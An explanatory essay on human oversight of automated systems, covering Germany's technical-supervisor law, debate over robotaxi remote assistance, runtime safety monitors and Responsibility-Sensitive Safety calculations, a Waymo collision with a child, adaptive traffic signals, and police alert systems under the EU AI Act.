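Germany has written remote assistance into law. In 2021 it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular operation and created the role of "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*). The supervisor must be human but doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

The vehicle must do all the driving without help. It must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the limits of its system or its licensed area, when a part fails, or when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It must then clearly alert the supervisor and supply the information they need.

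The supervisor must be able to assess the situation and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed, or suggest a different one. They must also interpret signals about the vehicle's condition, secure it after it has stopped, and switch it off if necessary. A 2022 ordinance adds rules on qualifications and delegation. It also requires the supervisor, after an emergency stop, to find out and record the cause before letting the vehicle continue.

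Suppose a van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line. The vehicle stops and proposes crossing the line to a remote supervisor, who checks the scene and approves. The vehicle still has to check for oncoming traffic and must refuse if the manoeuvre would put someone at risk. The software therefore can't decide alone to break a traffic rule, and the supervisor can't force the vehicle into a dangerous gap. The drawback is that the vehicle has to stop where an ordinary driver would probably have gone round the van without hesitating.

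Shi and colleagues classify the supervisor as a remote assistant, because the vehicle must always be able to evaluate the advice. Since December 2025 Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads under a separate five-year ordinance. German law can therefore treat remote assistance and remote driving differently, at least until the end of 2030.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks any useful automated vehicle will sometimes get stuck, and that asking a person for help is a sensible feature. But he objects to companies treating the person's answer as if it carried no responsibility for safety, and he thinks "assistant" is often a misleading word for that person. Andrew Miller also defends remote assistance in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026), which he wrote after several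 people contacted him believing that a Senate hearing had caught Waymo out.

His main argument, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, is a thought experiment about a trolley that follows a fixed path, so that the only task is to stop and go at traffic lights:

1. A person on board works the pedals. If they drive through a red light and hit someone, they are plainly a driver at fault.
2. The company moves the person to a remote centre and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. They still decide when the trolley moves.
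3. Software takes over most of the decisions, while the person watches and corrects it.
4. The software improves. The person stops watching and connects only when it asks whether a light is red or green. Pressing "go" still sends the trolley through the junction.
5. The company changes the job title from "driver" to "remote assistant" and leaves the technology alone.

Koopman asks at which step in this sequence the person stopped being responsible for entering on a red light. The new job title can't have ended that responsibility, and he finds no other step that obviously did.

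A sequence of small steps doesn't prove that its two ends are the same, though. In step 4 the person loses the duty to notice danger, which is a large part of a driver's job. Koopman allows for this in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, where he separates a "supervisor", who must notice when to intervene, from a "decider", who only answers the system's requests. A decider has the narrower responsibility of taking reasonable care over each answer. That claim is weaker than the title of his earlier article, *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), but much easier to defend. SAE also includes recognising objects and events in its definition of the driving task, so a person who identifies the colour of a light is doing a small part of it.

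The companies reply that the vehicle always makes the final decision. Waymo told the Senate that a remote person's information is "just one additional input". Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* points out that in modern cars the accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer. He also argues that the company had no reason to ask unless the answer can change what the vehicle does, and if it can, the person giving it affects safety.

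The power to reject advice is still a real safeguard, but its strength depends on what the software already knows. Suppose that the software gives a probability *q* that the light is green, and that the remote person identifies lights correctly 99% of the time. If the person answers "green", the probability becomes

p = 0.99q / (0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)).

In this simplified model, which doesn't describe any company's software, *q* is the probability the software gives to a green light before the remote person answers. If *q* is 0.1%, an answer of "green" raises the probability to only about 9%, and the vehicle should not go. If *q* is 50%, the same answer raises it to 99%, and the vehicle will probably go. The vehicle can therefore catch a wrong answer when its own evidence is good, but it has little reason to ask in those cases. The 99% may also be too high, because the person sees the light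 only through the vehicle's cameras.

Vehicles have acted on wrong answers from remote workers. In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi entered a junction on red after a remote worker wrongly indicated that it could go. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, lost control and fell, though no injuries were reported. Markey's office describes another Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The companies can't rely on the vehicle to reject every dangerous answer, and their case would be stronger if they limited the questions to those where a mistake does little harm. A wrong answer about a closed lane will often just lead the car to a row of cones, where it can stop, but one about a red light can put it in front of crossing traffic.

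Koopman also points out that a remote person can help only if the vehicle recognises that it needs help. Machine-learning software can be confident and wrong in a scene unlike its training data, and then it sends no request. He notes that robotaxis from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. A Cruise robotaxi that had hit a pedestrian dragged her along the road because it began moving again without waiting for remote help. Companies can make their software ask more readily, but that costs money and delays passengers. If a company treats every request as a failure, its engineers have a reason to make the software ask less readily, and a fall in requests could then mean that the vehicles have become more capable or merely more overconfident.

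## The case for goals and limits set before the system runs

Many vehicle-safety engineers and traffic engineers want people to do most of their overseeing before the system runs, by choosing its goals, setting limits it may not cross, testing it, and deciding on which roads and in what weather it may operate. They think people have no other real control over decisions that take a fraction of a second. Another reason is that a vehicle designed to ask for help when its confidence is low won't ask when it makes a mistake with high confidence, whereas a maximum speed applies in both cases.

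The best-known version of this argument for vehicles is *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, three engineers at Mobileye, a company that sells driving technology. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, argues that engineers should put explicit, checkable limits around a large AI model in a vehicle rather than make the model the part that everyone has to trust. Traffic experts at a 2021 round table came to a similar view about city-wide signal systems, according to *Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Traffic Systems (ITS)*, written by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS with Huawei. They thought it might be better to define guarantees and monitor them in real time than to try to control everything such a system does.

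The best reason to set goals and limits in advance is that a limit applies to every decision, however long the system has been running. A car that issues 20 commands a second issues 72,000 an hour, and a software check can test the last as thoroughly as the first. Engineers can also inspect a limit before anyone gets hurt, which they can't do with a driver's attention. But a badly chosen limit is wrong in every car in the fleet at once, and limits can miss whole situations, such as the stopped school buses described in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

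### A simple check around complex software

Nobody can read through a large neural network and confirm that it will never steer into a wall. A runtime monitor makes this less necessary. The usual design has the name "simplex architecture", and Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, describe its three parts:

1. The advanced controller does the driving whenever possible. It can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.
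2. The baseline controller is much simpler and has a modest aim, such as braking in its lane. Engineers can prove what it will do.
3. The decision module compares the situation with a fixed condition. If the condition fails, the module gives control to the baseline controller, and it switches back once the condition holds again with some margin.

The condition has to fail early enough, because once the car is about to hit something, the baseline controller can't stop it either. The decision module therefore has to check whether the baseline controller could still avoid a collision if it took over now, which is a narrower question than whether the plan is dangerous. As long as the baseline controller could, the advanced controller may take any action, and the safety proof doesn't depend on how that controller works.

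According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on critical equipment, with the old controller ready to take over, and someone has to design the switching rule for each system. People exercise control when they design that rule, months before the car encounters a situation where it applies.

A single fallback may be too crude. Eberhart and colleagues give a car two fallback layers for crossing a lane of traffic to reach a stopping place on the shoulder. The first guarantees that the car will reach its stopping place without a collision, provided the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the second layer takes over and guarantees only that the car will avoid a collision. The researchers proved both guarantees mathematically, and each proof required them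 to write down their assumptions about other drivers. A reviewer can dispute those assumptions more easily than the learned behavior of a neural network.

Companies already use variants of this idea. Einride, which runs trucks without a cab, combines machine learning with a deterministic safety component, which always gives the same output for the same input, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026). Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a "hard backstop" for paths that would break these limits or risk a collision. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

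Waymo's layer, however, is also AI-based, and the company says the layer draws on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. It may well catch more than a simple rule would. But the case for a runtime monitor depends on engineers being able to prove what the monitor will do, which they can't easily do for a second neural network. Two networks trained on similar data may also make the same mistake. Waymo would have a stronger argument if it published which checks are fixed rules and which are learned.

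### The shortest safe distance to the car ahead

The decision module needs a condition that a computer can evaluate in milliseconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a set of them called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They started from the "duty of care" in the law of civil wrongs, which tells people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and tried to turn it into mathematics. RSS has five rules:

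- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is something others give you, and you may not take it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car won't cause an accident and will leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on all sides, can't stop one of them from swerving into it.

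The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes as well. The gap is safe if the rear car still comes to a stop behind the front one. This gives

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂),

or zero if the result is negative.

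| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe distance between the cars | To be found |
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) |
| ρ | Response time, the delay before the rear car brakes | 0.75 s |
| a | The most the rear car may accelerate during that delay | 2 m/s² |
| b₁ | The least the rear car will brake after the delay | 6 m/s² |
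| b₂ | The hardest braking by the front car that the rear car allows for | 7 m/s² |

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes the response time and the two braking values from UN Regulation 157, the rule for Level 3 cars. The regulation uses them in a different model, and the value of *a* is an assumption, so the result illustrates the formula and isn't an official distance.

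During the response time, the rear car covers 21.4 metres and speeds up to 29.3 m/s. It then needs 71.4 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 55.1 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 21.4 + 71.4 − 55.1 = 37.7 metres, or about 1.4 seconds of driving. That is less than the two seconds that driving instructors often recommend, mainly because the car in the example responds quickly.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one value and keeps the others.

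| Change | Minimum distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 38 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 68 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 73 m |
| The front car may brake at 9 m/s² | 50 m |
| The front car may stop dead | 93 m |

If the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² when the engineers assumed 7, a gap of 38 metres may be too short and the guarantee fails. The engineers could assume that any car ahead might stop dead, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally under such a rule. Even raising the assumed braking from 7 to 9 m/s² would cut the capacity of one lane from about 2,370 cars an hour to about 1,840, if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

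Software is no better than people at deciding how much road capacity a society should give up to lower the risk of crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values that govern this trade-off, with different ones for wet or icy roads. According to *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023), a later industry standard, IEEE 2846-2022, addresses the assumptions used in automated vehicles about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. A committee that sets a braking value has more influence over rear-end crashes than any remote assistant could.

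When the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the car to brake by at least b₁ after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this is enough by dividing the drive into stretches, each of which begins with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the formula has left just enough room for the car to respond, so the next stretch also begins with a safe gap. The same reasoning covers the rest of the journey. When several cars are nearby, the software works out the highest acceleration allowed in relation to each one and stays within the lowest of these limits, so it doesn't need to analyse them all together.

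Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the same-lane rule with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They then translated the verified rule into Python code using a method that preserves the proof. The proof assumes cars move as its equations describe, so they also used monitors that compare a car's actual motion with the equations and detect when the proof no longer applies.

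These safeguards depend on the car detecting what is in front of it, because the formula uses the distance that the sensors report. If the perception software misses a stopped lorry, the monitor will measure the distance to the next car it can detect and wrongly register a safe gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to be able to detect any object. If each misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million. But fog or a dirty windscreen can affect both at once, which could make joint misses far more common. Waymo makes a similar case for combining cameras, lidar and radar, which have different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues add that perception software should be able to report "unknown" when it can't identify an object or when its sensors are working outside their intended conditions. A monitor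 can respond to that report by slowing the car, but it can't correct for a mistake that the software reports with confidence.

### What a safety case has to show

A monitor covers only the dangers that someone specified in advance. A company needs a broader argument to decide whether a vehicle may carry passengers without a driver, and that argument usually takes the form of a safety case. Engineers borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

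A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets in daylight and dry weather. The company breaks this into smaller claims. The car must detect when rain begins and respond to it. It must stop for pedestrians, even if one brake circuit has failed. Someone must investigate crashes after the launch. Each claim needs evidence, such as a proof, a test or driving records, and a reason why that evidence supports it. A reviewer can then look for weak evidence or reasoning. For instance, a thousand successful stops for a dummy on a test track are weak evidence that the car will stop for a child half hidden by a parked van.

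Einride's published self-assessment refers to three standards with roughly separate scopes. ISO 26262 deals with broken hardware and software bugs. ISO/PAS 21448 deals with harm from a system that has not broken, such as a camera that works as designed but confuses a white lorry with the sky. UL 4600 covers what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stressed the difference between the first two kinds of danger in 2017, when they complained that no standard covered bad driving decisions by a car in perfect working order.

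Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a statistical argument against relying on crash-free mileage as evidence that self-driving cars are safe. They put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours, which is about 30 million miles at 30 mph. Cars with exactly the same rate would have about a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident, so a clean record over that distance can't distinguish them from perfect cars. Testing whether cars were a thousand times safer than human drivers would take at least 30 billion miles, and a company that then changed its planning software would have to start again.

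Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. At the rate given in the 2017 paper, human drivers would have had about seven fatal accidents over that distance, so the record is long enough for a rough comparison with people. It is still 150 times too short for the stricter target. Because Waymo kept changing its software along the way, the mileage is useful evidence about the average safety of many versions, but it can't show that the latest update is safe.

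Companies fill the gap with simulation. Waymo prefers "closed-loop" simulation, in which the other cars react to what its vehicle does, and says it runs tens of billions of simulated miles a week. In a plain replay of recorded traffic, a simulated car can cut in front of another without making it brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator may reproduce the accident rate of one version of the software and still be wrong about the next. The new version might occasionally confuse human drivers with an odd manoeuvre, and the simulator won't show the resulting crash if nobody modelled that confusion. Because its simulated drivers are models too, closed-loop simulation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and it is better at finding faults than at proving that none are left.

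Fixed tests are also weak because a manufacturer that knows the scenarios can tune its car to pass them. ITF recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and randomise them. It also wants manufacturers to report incidents, along with how far and in what surroundings their vehicles drove. Regulators need the distance to judge whether ten incidents are many or few.

Someone also has to judge the finished safety case. Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to decide whether a system is safe enough to deploy, so outsiders can criticise them, but the company still applies them to its own cars. ITF notes that most of the relevant skills are in the private sector and that authorities need to build up their own. Until they do, a regulator may approve a long safety case because nobody on its staff can find the flaw in it.

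### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives this order of events in a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026):

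1. The girl got out of a car that was queuing in the opposite lane. She moved quickly into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it.
2. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, and hit her near its front right headlight.
3. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately.
4. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services, and later directed the car to the kerb.

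The agent therefore did nothing to prevent the collision, and couldn't have. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, that takes about 0.7 seconds. A signal takes about 0.3 seconds to reach one of Waymo's US centres and return, at the company's median latency. An agent already watching the right camera would have had about 0.4 seconds to see the girl, decide and react. The agent was useful after the collision, when a response within minutes was fast enough.

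Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much energy at that speed as at 6 mph, so the difference matters a great deal to a child. But the estimate comes from Waymo's own peer-reviewed model, and the NTSB's account gives no impact speed or cause. Waymo's comparison is also with a human driver "in this same situation", which seems to mean one who had approached at the same speed. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). A careful driver might have seen them and slowed down before the girl appeared.

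A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. If the Waymo had room to slow from 17 mph to 6, it also had room to stop completely from the square root of 17² − 6², or just under 16 mph. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. This calculation is rough because real braking isn't constant and the girl was also moving. But it suggests that two earlier decisions affected the outcome more than any supervisor could have that morning. One was where to end the slow zone, and the other was Waymo's decision about how fast its cars may pass a line of stopped vehicles outside a school.

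The crash supports the case for setting limits in advance and also shows how hard it is to choose them. The fourth RSS rule requires care where visibility is limited, but it doesn't specify how fast engineers should assume a hidden child might run. If they assume a sprint from behind every parked car, robotaxis will drive very slowly through most of a city, but if they assume a walk, some children will move faster than the cars allow for.

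### How traffic lights adapt

Traffic engineers have worked this way for decades. Nobody in a city's control room decides when an ordinary light turns green. Under adaptive signal control, the system repeats a short cycle of steps:

1. Detectors count the vehicles that approach. Many are loops of wire under the road surface that register the metal of a passing car. Others are cameras or radars.
2. Software estimates each queue by taking the previous queue, adding arrivals and subtracting departures.
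3. Every few seconds, it compares the cost of holding the present green with the cost of ending it.
4. The controller at the junction carries out the choice if it stays within the limits that engineers have fixed.

Suppose a main road has a green light while nine cars wait on a side road. Cars leave a queue one every two seconds, and each change of lights stops all traffic for five seconds. One more car will reach the junction on the main road in four seconds. If the software holds the green for it, the nine cars each wait another six seconds, or 54 seconds in total. If the software ends the green, the side road takes 18 seconds to clear and the two changes take ten, so the main-road car waits about 24 seconds after it arrives. The software should end the green because that adds less total waiting.

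Now suppose that only three cars are waiting, and a group of eight is four seconds away on the main road. Holding the green costs the three cars 20 seconds each, or 60 car-seconds. Ending it costs the eight cars about 12 seconds each, or 96. This time it should hold. (These numbers are invented, and a real system would also look several changes ahead.)

The important choice is what to count. The example counts cars, so a bus with 50 passengers has the same weight as a car carrying only its driver, and a person waiting to cross has none. Fraunhofer IKS lists throughput, delay, the number of stops and the length of queues among the goals such a system can weigh against each other. It adds that some people will inevitably be worse off while the system pursues the best result for the whole city. Council members can debate those weights in a public meeting, which wouldn't be sensible for a single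 green light.

Neighbouring junctions also need coordinated signal timing. If two junctions are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, the second light should turn green about 29 seconds after the first. If six cars are already waiting at the second light, it needs to turn green about 12 seconds earlier so that they are out of the way when the others arrive. Each junction's controller therefore needs data on the traffic about to arrive from neighbouring junctions.

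SCOOT, a system that British researchers developed in the 1970s and that many cities still use, controls traffic lights with a fairly simple traffic model. It lengthens or shortens each green light by a few seconds at a time and adjusts the timing between junctions in similarly small steps. An engineer can usually trace why a light changed early.

The newer design that Fraunhofer IKS describes learns much more from data. Neural networks find and classify vehicles in video from each junction, and a local computer uses the results to summarise the traffic. Forecasting and optimisation software then adjusts the plans of many junctions at once and sends them to the controllers on the street. This design can respond to a crash across town, which a system confined to one corridor can't. It is also harder to predict. Changing the lights alters how people plan their journeys, and drivers may start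 using a quiet residential street that nobody meant them to use.

It is hard to say how much better the learned systems are. Fraunhofer IKS found that researchers use different measures, artificial scenarios and different simulators, which makes their results hard to compare. Before-and-after studies on real streets avoid the simulator, but if a city hasn't adjusted its old timetable for ten years, almost any new system will look impressive beside it. A fair test would compare the learned system with a well-tuned SCOOT or a freshly revised timetable on the same streets.

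England's smart motorways show why an average safety figure isn't enough, even when it comes from real roads. On the "all-lane running" type, the hard shoulder became a permanent traffic lane, and electronic signs changed the speed limit according to conditions. A trial showed better road safety overall, according to Fraunhofer IKS, but the government still paused the rollout. A driver who broke down might be stuck in a live lane, and the danger depended on the distance between emergency refuge areas and on how quickly staff responded. The planners had set many limits before they first opened these roads, but they hadn't fully considered these two factors, which were among the most important.

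### What the conflict monitor and the control room can do

A learned traffic-signal system can cause delays and annoy residents, but it shouldn't be able to send two streams of traffic into each other. Fraunhofer IKS expects the new systems to work through existing junction controllers, which already prevent green signals in conflicting directions. Much of the protection at a junction therefore comes from equipment that contains no AI, although the EU AI Act treats AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk.

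The conflict monitor is a further check on the controller. It measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it responds to the lights that are actually on, even if the software commanded something else. A technician programs it beforehand with the combinations of green lights that are allowed. If any other combination appears for more than a fraction of a second, perhaps because of a short circuit, the monitor cuts off the controller and sets the junction's lights flashing. In North America, drivers treat a junction with flashing red on every side as an all-way stop. The lights usually keep flashing until a technician has found the fault and reset the monitor.

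Conflict monitors are about as good as runtime monitors can be, because the dangerous condition is easy to define, the device can measure it directly, and the fallback is slow but familiar to drivers. A car has none of these advantages. Its monitor has to rely on an interpretation of camera and lidar data, and a sudden stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash. The success of conflict monitors therefore doesn't show that a car's monitor will work as well. Conflict monitors also can't help when a junction loses power completely. Waymo says it designs its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school.

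Staff in a traffic control room work on a slower timescale. They can typically switch a district to a signal plan for a football match, lengthen the greens on a diversion route, clear a path for a fire engine, put a misbehaving junction back on its fixed timetable or send a technician. In a well-designed system, the equipment at the junction prevents both the staff and the software from ordering conflicting greens or cutting a pedestrian's crossing time below the minimum, so a tired operator can make traffic worse but can't easily cause deaths.

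Railways are moving towards a similar division of labour. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes one arrangement in which software reschedules delayed trains and carries out its own decisions. Supervisors review its performance and change its settings, such as which trains have priority and how long a delay must be before the software reacts.

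Electricity grids combine a fixed limit with a human decision more closely. When a power line carries too much current, it heats up and sags, and automatic equipment will eventually disconnect it. Operators can prevent this by having some power stations produce less and others more, but that takes time. Mussi and colleagues call the latest moment at which operators can start such a change the "last time to decide". If the line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the change takes ten, the operators have five minutes to choose. If they start later, the equipment will disconnect the line before the change is complete. This protects the line, but its current will move to neighbouring lines and may overload them too.

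## The case for a human decision before police or officials act on an alert

Limits set in advance can keep two streams of traffic apart, but they can't determine whether the woman in a camera image is the one the police are looking for. On this view, a person should decide that before the police stop or search anyone, and before an official issues a fine.

There are two reasons for a person to decide before police or officials act on an alert. First, a stop or a search interferes with someone's rights, and an apology afterwards doesn't undo that. Second, there is usually time to think, since an officer who receives an alert often has tens of seconds and an official with a fine to send has days.

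Requiring a human decision has critics on both sides. Police argue that alerts show a small number of officers where to go, so every extra check makes the alerts less useful. Some civil-liberties groups think a human check is too weak a protection and want to ban some uses outright. The dispute is partly about what has already happened by the time a person sees the alert.

### Live facial recognition

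Live facial recognition compares the faces of people who pass a camera with a watchlist, a database of faces that the police have put together.

1. Software finds each face in the camera's images.
2. A neural network turns the face into a template, a long list of numbers. Engineers train the network so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists.
3. The software compares the template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
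4. If a score passes a threshold, the system sends an officer an alert with the two pictures.
5. The officer compares the pictures, finds the person in the street and decides whether to approach.

One common way to score two templates, a and b, is to measure how closely they point in the same direction:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

In a simplified example, each face template has only three numbers. A passer-by has the template (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two people on the watchlist have (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives the passer-by a similarity score of 0.96 with the first person and 0.48 with the second. With a threshold of 0.9, the system issues an alert for the first person, but with a threshold of 0.97 it issues none, even if the passer-by is that person.

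Before an officer decides whether to act on an alert, somebody has already chosen whose faces go on the watchlist and where to set the match threshold, and those choices affect everyone who walks past. People walk at about 1.4 metres a second, so officers standing 50 metres beyond the camera have about 36 seconds between the moment it films a face and the moment that person reaches them. In that time they have to compare two pictures and find the person in a crowd. They can also see the person directly, which the software can't, and may notice, for example, that he is 20 years younger than the man on the watchlist.

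### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs a passing car, finds the plate in the image and converts it into text. It then checks the text against a list, such as one of stolen cars. If it finds a match, it alerts a patrol or a control room, and an officer decides whether to stop the car.

The officer can use the photograph to catch a misread plate, such as a B read as an 8, but not an outdated list entry. If a woman got her stolen car back last week and nobody updated the list, the photograph, the software's reading and the list all match, and the officer stops her. To prevent that, someone has to check the entry itself, perhaps by radio. Even then, the plate identifies only the car, not the driver.

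If a patrol waits one kilometre down the road and the car is doing 50 km/h, the officers have 72 seconds to check the alert before the car reaches them. A fine for driving in a bus lane is less urgent. Nothing is lost if an official looks at the picture the next morning, so a shortage of time doesn't justify sending such fines without a human check.

### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors are microphones spread over a neighbourhood. When several of them pick up a bang, software works out where it came from, using the fact that sound travels at about 343 metres a second and reaches the nearest microphone first. For two microphones,

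d₁ − d₂ = c(t₁ − t₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the bang, t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times and c is the speed of sound. Suppose two microphones stand 600 metres apart on a straight street, and the first picks up the bang half a second before the second. The bang was then about 172 metres closer to the first. If it came from somewhere on the street between them, it was 214 metres from the first microphone and 386 from the second. In a real neighbourhood the bang could have come from any direction, so the software needs at least a third microphone, and echoes from buildings can mislead it.

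Software called a classifier then estimates whether the bang was a gunshot or something else, such as a firework. If it labels the bang a likely gunshot, a human reviewer listens to the recording and confirms or rejects that label. If the reviewer confirms it, a dispatcher sends officers.

This alert identifies a place, not a person. The reviewer decides only whether the police should go there, and the officers who arrive decide whom to stop. But they arrive expecting a gun, so a reviewer's mistake can affect how they treat anyone in the street.

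The times below come from the examples above, except those for gunshots, which are rough assumptions.

| System | What the alert singles out | What the person can check | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Someone in a crowd | Two pictures, then the person | About 36 s |
| Number-plate reader, for a stop | A car | The photograph and the list entry | About 72 s |
| Number-plate reader, for a fine | A car | The same, and other records | Days |
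| Gunshot sensor, reviewer | A place | A short recording | Up to a minute |
| Gunshot sensor, officers | Nobody in particular | The scene | The drive there, then as long as they need |

### What the police gain, and why some people want a ban

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a police camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The software spots four of the five and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It sends about 14 alerts, four correct and about ten wrong, so officers have to look closely at 14 people instead of 10,000. No officer could do the same job by eye, because it would mean memorising thousands of faces.

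In this invented example, ten of the 14 alerts are wrong. The police can accept that if officers reject most of the ten before stopping anyone, and auditing real stops is the way to find out whether they do. These numbers are also the best argument for a human decision, because most automatic stops would be mistakes.

A supporter of a ban can accept all this and still object to the search itself. The software has measured the faces of all 10,000 people, who can't leave their faces at home as they could a phone. A human decision about the 14 people the officer looks at doesn't change that.

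Human review can correct a system's mistake too late to prevent harm. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for the police to arrest and search. If someone assesses the case only after the arrest, a suspect who is then released has already been wrongly held.

A human check may also make people trust a system more than they should. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, says on its podcast *The Human Interface* that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human isn't effective, he adds, the trust is misplaced. A city could then win approval for cameras it would otherwise have had to reject.

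These objections are strongest against live facial recognition. Drivers already have to display a plate that identifies the car, although a dense network of plate readers could record where each car goes. Gunshot sensors don't identify anybody, and the main worries are what else the microphones record and how officers behave when they arrive. But the facial recognition camera that measures 10,000 faces might also find a kidnapped child, and a complete ban would prevent that. The EU has tried to keep that use while banning most others.

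### Article 5 and real-time identification in public

The EU's AI Act bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. This means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing biometric data such as faces with a database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before running the comparison. The ban doesn't cover a search of last month's recordings.

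The exceptions are in Article 5, as reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The use must be strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
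- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting. A general watchlist of thousands of people seems unlikely to meet that condition. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and keep to limits of time, place and person.

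A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start at once, but must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The police must also report each use to the data-protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

All this applies only in countries that have passed a law allowing such use. Without one, the ban has no exceptions. Countries may also choose stricter rules.

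Article 5 therefore requires a human decision at two points. A judge decides whether the search may happen, and has more time and independence than an officer in the street. After an alert, no one may make a decision that harms a person's legal position "based solely on the output" of the system. The judge's decision answers part of the case for a ban, because it comes before the camera measures anyone's face. The emergency rule weakens that answer, since the police can scan for up to a day before they ask for approval.

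### Article 14 and the two-person check

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, where the law permits it, and systems that dispatch police or decide which calls get priority. Gunshot sensors that send out patrols probably fall into the second group. A number-plate reader that only matches text against a list doesn't clearly fit any of the high-risk categories.

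According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text after the 2026 amendments, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to fit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
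- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
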